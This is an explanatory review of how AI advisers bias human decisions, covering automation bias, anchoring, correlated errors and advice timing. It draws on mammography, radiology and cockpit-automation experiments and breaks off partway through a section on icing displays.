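# How bias arises between people and AI advisers, and what time pressure does to it

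## What it means for a human-AI team to be biased

In many jobs, an AI system now recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Such a system is an AI adviser, which older studies call a decision aid or decision support system. One common reason for keeping the person is to catch the system's mistakes. Research since the 1990s has found this check less reliable than it seems, because the advice changes what the person looks for and believes. Together, the person and the system can make systematic errors that neither makes alone, or make their existing ones more often. Checking also takes time, so a person in a hurry may check less.

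### Ten mammogram readers

Breast screening is a good place to study this because researchers can track a reader's eyes across the image. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) gave 60 mammograms to ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Six weeks later, the same readers read the same mammograms again with a commercial AI system, which put a prompt on any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

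Readers work quickly, with median reading times from 25 seconds for a case without prompts to 34 seconds for one with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press account of the full study. The researchers set no time limit. The pressure in this job comes from volume, because the official guidance, *Breast screening*, requires each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year.

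Fourteen of the 60 cases were cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The readers caught a median of 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they also fixated slightly less often on those images, 0.44 times a second against 0.47. The researchers, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), attributed the misses to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of looking for and weighing other information. It leads people to make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice.

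The gaze difference is small compared with the 32-point drop, so readers may well have looked at some of the missed cancers and dismissed them. The results for wrong prompts also don't fit well with the idea that readers simply obeyed the AI. Of 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers cleared a median of 21% unaided and 39% with the AI. One normal mammogram had three false prompts, and the number of readers who marked something suspicious on it fell from six to two. Perhaps the low scores on those prompts (35, 35 and 10) reassured them. Alternatively, readers may have become less willing to recall women in the second round, which was the AI round for every reader. That alone would lead them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women.

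A narrower search is not harmful in itself. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists over 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area against 11.1%) and spent longer looking at the lesions (5.4 seconds against 4.4). Reading time stayed at about half a minute per case. Their accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 means perfectly separating cancers from healthy cases. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers said that a low AI score probably reassured readers and moved them faster through clearly normal cases. This saves effort when the breast is healthy but risks missing a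 cancer that the AI has scored low.

An AI display does not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists chest X-rays with boxes that simulated an AI's output. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at more of the lung than without boxes and took about five seconds longer. On the 12 images where the boxes missed the nodule and marked nothing else, two radiologists did slightly better with boxes on, while the third fell from eight correct to two. The third radiologist also had the shortest reading times and followed the boxes in 95% of all cases. This is consistent with haste increasing reliance on the boxes, but one person's results cannot establish that.

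### Three sources of error

Some errors come from the person. A standard example is base rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to how common something is. Suppose 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and gives a negative result for 90% of women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 without it. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, which surprises many physicians.

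Other errors come from the AI. If one outcome is over-represented in the training data, which is known as class imbalance, the system will favour that outcome. For example, a tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak may diagnose dengue in people who have a cold.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, put these two faults together. Their 46 online participants judged from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, and then saw the advice of a tool. One version of the tool had learned from balanced data, the other from data with too much dengue. The imbalance made it harder for participants to rely on the tool when it was right and disregard it when it was wrong, and it reinforced their neglect of base rates. The researchers call the result compound human-AI bias. It is one small study of lay people, and it shows that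 such compounding can happen rather than how often it does.

Human-AI team bias is the wider term for a systematic error in the joint decision that is absent, or smaller, when the person and the AI work separately. Researchers can test for it by giving the same cases to the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, then comparing the number and kinds of errors.

An experiment from the research programme that coined "automation bias" shows why the kinds matter. In the 1990s aviation was automating cockpits to reduce human error. Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, asked whether the new aids were causing new errors. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a test with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. Each student had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its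 red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong directive on six more. The students knew the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

| Average per participant | Person alone | Aid alone | Person with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 83.7 | 88 | 88.7 |
| Misses, out of 6 events on which the aid stayed silent | 0.18 | 6 | 2.44 |
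| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | none to follow | 6 | 3.92 |

Anyone who saw only the top row would call the aid a success, and on the whole it was one. The second row is the worrying one. People who missed almost nothing by themselves missed two events in five once they had an aid that usually told them where to look. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% correct on these events, but 2.44 misses in six comes to 59%.)

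In the strict sense, a team is biased only if the pair errs more often than either member does alone. The six silent events don't meet this definition, because the aid alone misses all of them and the pair still does better. People working with the aid did, however, repeat its errors on events they would have caught alone. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on research needs, written largely with military users in mind, uses the term more loosely, for any case in which the AI's accuracy directly affects the human's decision. The mammogram result on missed cancers also fits only this looser definition, since the AI alone caught none of those 14.

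Few studies allow the full comparison. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI, gathering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI alone. Across the whole set, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, calls it human augmentation when the pair beats the person and human-AI synergy when it beats both. That review covered mostly older, non-generative systems and found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23.

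A human-AI team's average score can hide a bias or suggest one that isn't there. A person who overrules a better adviser at random will make the team perform worse than the adviser alone, without any systematic error. A biased team can also perform well. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) models which cases the person and the AI each get right, and finds that a pair can outperform both members despite automation bias, as long as their errors are not correlated. It also describes a "dominance trap", in which an AI much stronger than the person gradually makes the person less willing to correct it.

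The person-alone condition also needs care. Von Felten and colleagues took each participant's judgement before showing the advice, but noticed that repeated use of the tool could shift even those first judgements. After an hour of working with an AI, a person's first judgements may therefore differ from those they would have made without it.

### "Akin to confirmation bias"

The National Academies committee explained why advice can have this effect on a competent person, and much of the later discussion repeats its explanation. People, it wrote, often "anchor on the recommendation of the AI system", which means they stay too close to the first value or answer they were given. They look for evidence only afterwards, which may lead them to "agree or disagree" with the recommendation. When the system is wrong, this raises the risk of human error in a way the committee called "akin to confirmation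 bias", the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. On this account, the person and the AI work in sequence rather than as independent judges, which makes them less reliable together.

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley (2023) describes the same sequence in nearly the same words, but as "creating confirmation bias", without the "akin to". She adds that the AI's biases compound the human's, so AI can worsen human decision bias when people expected it to help. Both passages rest on the same 2012 work by Endsley and Jones, so her article is not independent support for the committee. The experiments that the committee lists, with image analysts and air traffic controllers among others, mostly measured people's accuracy and speed. Their results fit the anchoring account but do not show directly that people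 looked for evidence in the AI's favour.

If the account is even roughly right, testing the AI alone and training the person separately will miss part of the problem, as von Felten (2025) argues in the position paper *Beyond Isolation*. He asks researchers to study how human and AI biases interact and to build a framework that matches each compound bias with a remedy. His later experiment on dengue and base rates is one attempt to study such an interaction.

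### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

Bias in a human-AI team resembles confirmation bias. In both, an early answer influences where people look, and they pay less attention to evidence that would overturn it. A radiologist who looks longer at the region the AI marked and passes quickly over the rest samples the image unevenly, much as someone with a favourite theory samples the facts.

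In classic confirmation bias, though, people favour their own prior belief, which they may have held for years and may have reasons to defend. A reader who opens an image with the AI's marks already on it has not yet formed a belief about it and adopts the AI's. Calling this confirmation bias does not tell us how hard the adopted belief is to correct. It might be easier to give up, because nobody loses face by dropping it, but it might also be harder to examine, because the reader never went through the reasoning that produced it.

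Trusting a source that is usually right becomes a bias only when people give the source more weight than its record deserves or stop using better information they have. This is easy to judge in Skitka's simulator, where the gauges were always correct and the students knew it. Sensible trust is much harder to distinguish from automation bias when people read mammograms, because they have no such gauge to check.

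Omission errors fit the analogy with confirmation bias worst. When an aid stays silent, people often just stop looking, which is closer to delegating a task than to defending a belief. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring did make more errors. Skitka points out that commission errors can arise in two ways, because people may never check the other instruments or may notice a contrary reading and discount it. Only the second looks much like confirmation bias. Her second experiment, with 144 students, gives some reason to treat omission and commission errors separately. Students who had learned about both kinds of error in training followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives out of six, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review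 of earlier experiments, treats both kinds of error as products of automation bias and explains them largely through attention.

The committee's phrase "agree or disagree" allows for a better outcome. A person who treats the recommendation as a claim to test, and looks for evidence that would refute it, is doing what the job requires.

### Advice first, or own judgement first

The timing of the advice matters a lot. In the advice-first order, the person sees the advice before or while examining the case, as the mammogram readers did in their second round. In the own-judgement-first order, the person commits to an answer, then sees the advice and may revise the answer.

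Own judgement first leaves a record of what the person thought before the advice, so researchers can measure reliance, meaning how far the final decision follows the advice, whether or not the advice is right. For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. For yes-or-no answers and diagnoses, researchers count changes of mind. When wrong advice turns a correct first judgement into a wrong one, they call it negative consultation. Von Felten and colleagues count this as over-reliance and compare it with cases where people rightly kept their first answer.

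Such counts leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because agreement does not show whether the person relied on the advice. They therefore miss one of the errors, false confirmation, in which the person makes a mistake and the AI reinforces it by making the same one. This error most closely resembles classic confirmation bias, because the belief being reinforced is the person's own.

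Misleading representation can occur in either order. It happens when a display, cue, confidence figure or explanation makes wrong advice look better supported than it is, or makes alternatives harder to see. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Pesapane gives two examples from his field. An output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. A heat map of the regions behind a score shows where the system found something but not why, which can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

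Pesapane tells trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on its answer. This is a clinician's judgement, which researchers have begun to test. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares AI-first and human-first workflows, with the same readers using both in random order. Following Pesapane's advice requires a full unaided reading of every case, and a reader with 25 seconds per case may not have time for that.

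## Models of how two checks become less than two

A full unaided reading is slow, but it gives the team a second judgement that the AI has not influenced. Simple arithmetic shows how much that independence helps and how easily a team loses it.

### Parallel and serial checking

In parallel checking, the person and the AI judge a case separately, and someone then compares their answers. In serial checking, the person judges after seeing the AI's answer.

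Suppose the person gets a yes-or-no question wrong in 20% of cases and the AI gets it wrong in 10%. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, both are wrong in 20% × 10% = 2% of cases. They are both right in 72% and disagree in the other 26%.

Comparing answers cannot expose the 2% of cases where both the person and the AI are wrong, because their wrong answers match. The team's error rate therefore cannot fall below 2%, and it gets that low only if the team settles every disagreement correctly. In 100 cases, the AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements and the person in 8. A team that always sides with the AI makes 10 errors, the same as the AI alone, and a team that tosses a coin makes 15 on average. To beat the AI, the team has to settle more than 18 of the 26 correctly, so it needs some way to tell which answer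 to believe in each case.

Now let the same person see the AI's answer first. Suppose wrong advice raises the person's error rate from 20% to 50%, and right advice lowers it to 5%. The AI is right in 90% of cases and wrong in 10%, so the team's error rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 4.5% + 5% = 9.5%

The AI's advice cuts the person's error rate from 20% to 9.5%, but the team hardly beats the AI alone. The person catches half of the AI's errors but loses nearly all of that gain by overruling the AI when it is right. If the person erred in more than 55% of the cases where the AI was wrong, the team would do worse than the AI alone.

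A rise of 30 percentage points is large but plausible. The mammogram readers' detection rate fell by about as much on the cancers that the AI had failed to mark. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial with a smaller effect, in which wrong recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 points, even after 20 hours of training in AI literacy. If the rise were 16 points instead, the team in the example would err in 8.1% of cases.

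### Errors that coincide anyway

Errors can still be correlated when the judgements are kept apart. Amoei and colleagues point to a 1986 software experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 versions of a program. Different programmers had written the versions separately, yet the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

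One reason is that some cases are hard for both the person and the AI. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with error rates of 5% for the person and 2% for the AI, and half are hard, with rates of 35% and 18%. The overall rates are still 20% and 10%, and within each half the errors are independent. But both are wrong in 3.2% of cases, not the 2% you would get by multiplying the overall rates. This seems to happen to some extent in mammography, since Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

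They want hospitals to measure this overlap before adopting a system. In their invented example, a hospital checks 1,000 cases and finds that clinicians err in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would err in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital finds that both err in 1.5%, about twice as many. They suggest that a hospital reject a system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. Demonstrating independence, however, takes far more data than detecting a large overlap. At the example's error rates, a clinician and an AI whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits of 20,000.

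Separate judgements can still be very useful. A study of more than 2,100 written patient cases and over 40,000 diagnoses found that pooling human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* says this is because people and AI systems make systematically different errors, which cancel out. With this kind of pooling, nobody has to decide whom to believe after seeing the other's answer.

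When the two do interact, the AI can lose its independence as well. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other answered first and then pasted its answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. According to Amoei and colleagues, a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial found that the AI repeated all of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Answering first therefore protects the physician's judgement, but the AI's judgement stays independent only if the system withholds the physician's answer from it.

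The order made little difference to the overall scores. Physicians scored 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, a gap well within chance, against 75% with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9% better. But the AI alone scored 87% (90% in the abstract), so physicians who followed it would usually have done well. The trial's reported results don't separate out the cases where the AI was wrong, which is where judging a case before seeing the AI's answer should help.

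### A biased check

A person who checks an AI's answer usually looks for further evidence. To update their belief by Bayes' rule, they should multiply the odds that the answer is right by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding that evidence if the answer is right divided by the probability of finding it if the answer is wrong.

Suppose a doctor is 75% confident in an AI's diagnosis, which is odds of 3 to 1, and then finds a symptom that fits it. Such a symptom turns up with probability 0.9 if the AI is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, because many illnesses share symptoms. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. The odds rise to 3.86 to 1, so the doctor should now be about 79% confident.

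A doctor who treats the symptom as three times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90% confidence. The gap between the doctor's confidence and the justified level widens as the check goes on. Three independent details of the same strength should raise confidence to 86%, but this doctor reaches 99%.

In this example, finding no support is more informative than finding it. Supporting detail is missing with probability 0.1 if the AI is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, so a doctor who looks and finds none should drop from 75% to 50% confidence. Support turns up in 85% of cases, and the correct confidence across all cases still averages 75%. An honest check separates more trustworthy answers from less trustworthy ones, but it should not raise confidence on average. A doctor who goes to 90% after finding support and stays at 75% after finding none will be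 about 88% confident on average, although the AI is still right 75% of the time. Researchers can look for this pattern by asking people how confident they are before and after checking.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put several biases into one formula:

final odds = (likelihood ratio of the case data)^α × (likelihood ratio of the AI's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

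When all three exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. In anchoring, β is above 1, so the AI's output gets too much weight. In confirmation bias, γ is above 1, so the person's prior belief gets too much weight. The phrase "akin to confirmation bias" conflates the two biases.

The doctor in the example also overweights the case data that favour the AI. Rastogi and colleagues call this selective accessibility and model it with α. But a single α does not quite capture it, because a higher α would also give more weight to evidence against the AI. The formula would need one exponent for supporting evidence and a lower one for contrary evidence.

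### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula also assumes that the case data and the AI's output are independent evidence once the true answer is fixed. This assumption often fails because the person and the AI are looking at the same case.

Suppose a radiologist who is 80% reliable and an AI that is 90% reliable both report a condition that half of the patients have. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. But if the AI's answer already reflects everything the radiologist noticed in the X-ray, the radiologist's agreement adds nothing and the probability is 90%. Anyone who still calculated 97% would be counting the shared evidence twice.

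In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report the main test of this error. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI's probabilities were based only on the X-ray.

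The researchers compared the same radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI to see how advice changed a judgement. They had 33 radiologists read every case under all four experimental conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. Another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. Most of the medical conditions being assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. They set no time limit, and the radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes per case, so haste is unlikely to explain the results.

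The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have outperformed 86% of them. The AI's advice narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and its own by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. Access to the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

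To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log of final odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log of own odds)

A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has b and d equal to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, treating the two as entirely separate.

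Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but by itself it never leads to a worse decision than having no advice, because the person still moves in the right direction and just stops short. Ignoring the overlap is more dangerous because it can move the person in the wrong direction.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an image and puts the probability at 40%. The AI, working from the same image, puts it at 30%. The radiologist has already allowed for the shadow, so the AI's lower figure may well be a reason to lower the estimate, even though 30% looks like evidence for the condition when compared with the 10% base rate. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist instead raises the estimate to about 50%.

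The radiologists' estimates showed the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them. In the cases where the model predicted movement in the wrong direction, advice increased their average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ideal use of the same advice would have reduced the error by 0.085.

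This is good evidence that people combine overlapping evidence badly, but less direct evidence of how they reason. The researchers did not preregister the comparison of models, and they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. Results also varied between individuals, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

The low weight on the AI's evidence does not fit the usual picture of people who trust machines too much. It also fails to correct for the overlap, because discounting every AI score by the same proportion only makes the wrong adjustments smaller. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless training can correct these mistakes.

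### When following the AI is reasonable

People often have good reason to follow an AI against their own impression. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person's impression is right 80% of the time, with independent errors and two equally common answers. The AI is right and the person wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the reverse has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right with probability 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69%.

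If haste cuts the person's reliability to 65%, the two probabilities become 0.315 and 0.065, and the AI's answer is about 83% likely to be right. The person should follow the AI in both situations, but the case for doing so is stronger when the person is in a hurry.

Haste can also change which answer the person should choose. Someone who is 95% reliable on a clear image should overrule the 90% reliable AI. If a rushed look lowers their reliability to 85%, they should follow the AI instead. A sensible person will therefore rely more on the AI when time is short, so greater reliance under time pressure does not by itself show a bias.

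In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), the behavioural scientist Jason Collins makes a related objection to the word "anchoring". In the classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. Any influence was a mistake because the wheel carried no information about Africa, whereas an AI's recommendation is usually informative. Collins therefore treats the recommendation as a starting belief that people should revise as evidence comes in. He disputes Rastogi and colleagues' interpretation of their timed experiments for this reason.

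This objection is sound, but it does not justify every case of deference. If one case in ten is unusual, an AI that is right 90% of the time overall may be right in 95% of routine cases but only 45% of unusual ones. A person who recognises an unusual case and still follows the AI because of its 90% average is ignoring what they know about that case.

### What would show bias

Bias in reliance is a departure from the best use of the information the person had. Many studies use a simpler standard, that people should follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, but nobody can do that without knowing the answer. In the 26 disagreements out of 100, a person with no other information should side with the AI every time. Doing so changes a correct judgement to a wrong one in 8 cases, and each of these is a negative consultation even though the person made the best available choice.

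Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the better standard into a measurement. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then calculate two reference scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
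- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the better answer each time given that information.

The difference between these scores is the most a team can gain from combining its members case by case. When a real person falls short of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

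Suppose the case information would let an ideal decision-maker settle all 26 disagreements correctly, siding with the AI in 18. A person who also follows the AI in 18, but chooses which 18 at random, has exactly the right level of reliance. Yet they will settle about 11 wrongly. With the 2 shared errors, the team errs in 13% of cases, which is worse than the AI alone. This person's problem is that they cannot tell good advice from bad, and telling them to trust the AI more or less would not address it.

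Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a US law school admission test. The participants relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected. But this excess accounted for very little of the loss, most of which came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting them.

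Their main calculation sets a very high standard because it works out the best choice for each case from the same data that it then scores. This comes close to giving the ideal decision-maker the answers. A more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

The method also takes the person's information as given, which leaves out part of what matters under time pressure. Someone who glances at the AI's answer and looks no further may make perfect use of the little information they have. To judge whether stopping there was a mistake, researchers need to know what the person could have found in the time available and what they would have given up by looking. Skitka's simulator comes close to showing this, because the students could check each directive against reliable gauges.

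### The models and the averages

The serial example predicts that a team will do much better than the person alone and about as well as the AI alone. Results from experiments look broadly similar, but somewhat worse. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024; preprint titled *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*) pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

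The shortfall depended heavily on whether the AI or the person was better alone. When the AI was better, the team did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI, but when the person was better, the team outperformed both by 0.46.

One experiment in the set shows the contrast well, because its AI was 73% accurate on both of its tasks. People working alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. On classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. If the people's errors were independent of the AI's, teams that settled every disagreement correctly would have reached 88% on reviews and 95% on birds. The review teams fell about 19 points short of that, compared with about 5 for the bird teams. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging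 when to trust the AI, which in Guo and colleagues' terms would mean less discrimination loss.

A team can fall short of a better AI because the person follows its errors or because the person overrules its correct answers, and the averages cannot show which happened. Collins thinks overruling correct answers is the more common problem, and that people usually give good advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues' findings on radiologists partly support this view. Chance may also explain a little of the shortfall, because the better of two noisy scores is more likely to be a lucky one.

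The shortfall is also clearer in some periods than in others. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an article about a fact-checking experiment, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies, again found a shortfall. Results varied widely between experiments in both reviews, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular workplace.

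Some of the poor results may reflect how researchers design their experiments. To weigh a 90% reliable AI against an 80% reliable impression, people need some idea of both figures. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that few gave people a chance to learn these figures. A typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any conditions with such feedback.

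Teams with feedback did slightly better than the better member alone (0.12 standard deviations), and teams without it did slightly worse (−0.17), though either figure could be zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so some other difference between them may explain the gap. But participants who never learn how reliable the AI is can hardly be expected to give it the right weight, so their poor performance is weak evidence of bias.

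The newer synthesis also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the models, since dividing the work leaves fewer disagreements to settle and less shared evidence to count twice. The finding is only a correlation so far, and the 2024 review found just three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance.

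## Experiments on how advice is displayed

The models above treat the AI's answer as a verdict with a known reliability, but a real display also affects what else the person sees and thinks about. It can show one option and hide the rest, or highlight one place and draw attention away from others. It can give a confidence figure that the user cannot interpret, or attach a persuasive explanation to a wrong answer. Much of the early evidence comes from aviation, where researchers were testing computer-generated advice on professional pilots by the early 1990s.

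### One route on the map

Pilots often change route in flight to avoid storms. There are far too many possible routes to compare by hand, so a computer that proposes one is useful. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how such a proposal affects the pilot's own planning. Their 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, worked through the same four cases on a program that showed weather maps and calculated the time and fuel for any route. The program had three versions, and ten pilots used each:

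- Sketching only: pilots drew their own routes by clicking on navigation points.
- Constraints: pilots could also say how much turbulence and rain they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits.
- Automatic: pilots had both tools, and the computer proposed a route as soon as the case opened.

The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed so that the computer would recommend the worse of two routes. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together, instead of a western route.

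| Pilots out of 10 who went the computer's way | Sketching only | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: efficient route, fairly close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: clearly the most efficient direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: poor route between two storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: slightly shorter, but on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The first case shows how a suggestion can change what a pilot thinks about. Pilots who sketched had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in and saw that one leg would pass close to the storm. This made them ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten planned routes farther from the storm. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map, checked the fuel and accepted it. Six of the ten sketchers worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one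 in ten in each of the other groups.

The third case does not fit the possible explanation that people simply stop looking once they have an answer. Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers, yet four of the ten with suggestions still chose the computer's bad route. Several had rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, then fell back on the eastern route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. They held the alternative to a stricter standard than the suggestion, which does resemble confirmation bias.

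However, people can make this mistake without advice. One sketcher arrived at the same eastern route by choosing each leg on a single criterion and never comparing whole routes. Afterwards, both he and one of the pilots who had accepted the computer's suggestion said the western route was better. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because designers can't use it to identify which feature of the display misled the pilot.

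Removing the suggestions would have caused other problems. In the second case, four sketchers turned south into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking about eight minutes longer. In the third, one sketcher went around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the sensible route required.

Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reported on 27 flight dispatchers and 30 pilots. They concluded that an early suggestion influences both how people assess the situation and how they compare solutions. If so, seeing the advice first may change how a person looks at the evidence.

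### Displays that give orders

A checklist or warning can go further and recommend an action to the pilot. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early example from 1992, in which Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although cockpit indicators contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots who received it shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. The 25% figure suggests that the situation was confusing even without the faulty advice.

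Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, separated the effect of giving pilots instructions from that of giving them information. A command display shows the pilot how to respond, while a status display shows the problem and the pilot decides how to respond. They tested both on aircraft icing. Ice on the wings or the tailplane can cause a stall, but the two stalls need nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous.

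Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display. The displays were accurate 70% of the time. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report stall rates for the two displays combined. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

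Wrong information therefore did about five times as much harm as right information did good. If those rates held across all approaches, an aid that was right 70% of the time would produce a stall rate of

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%

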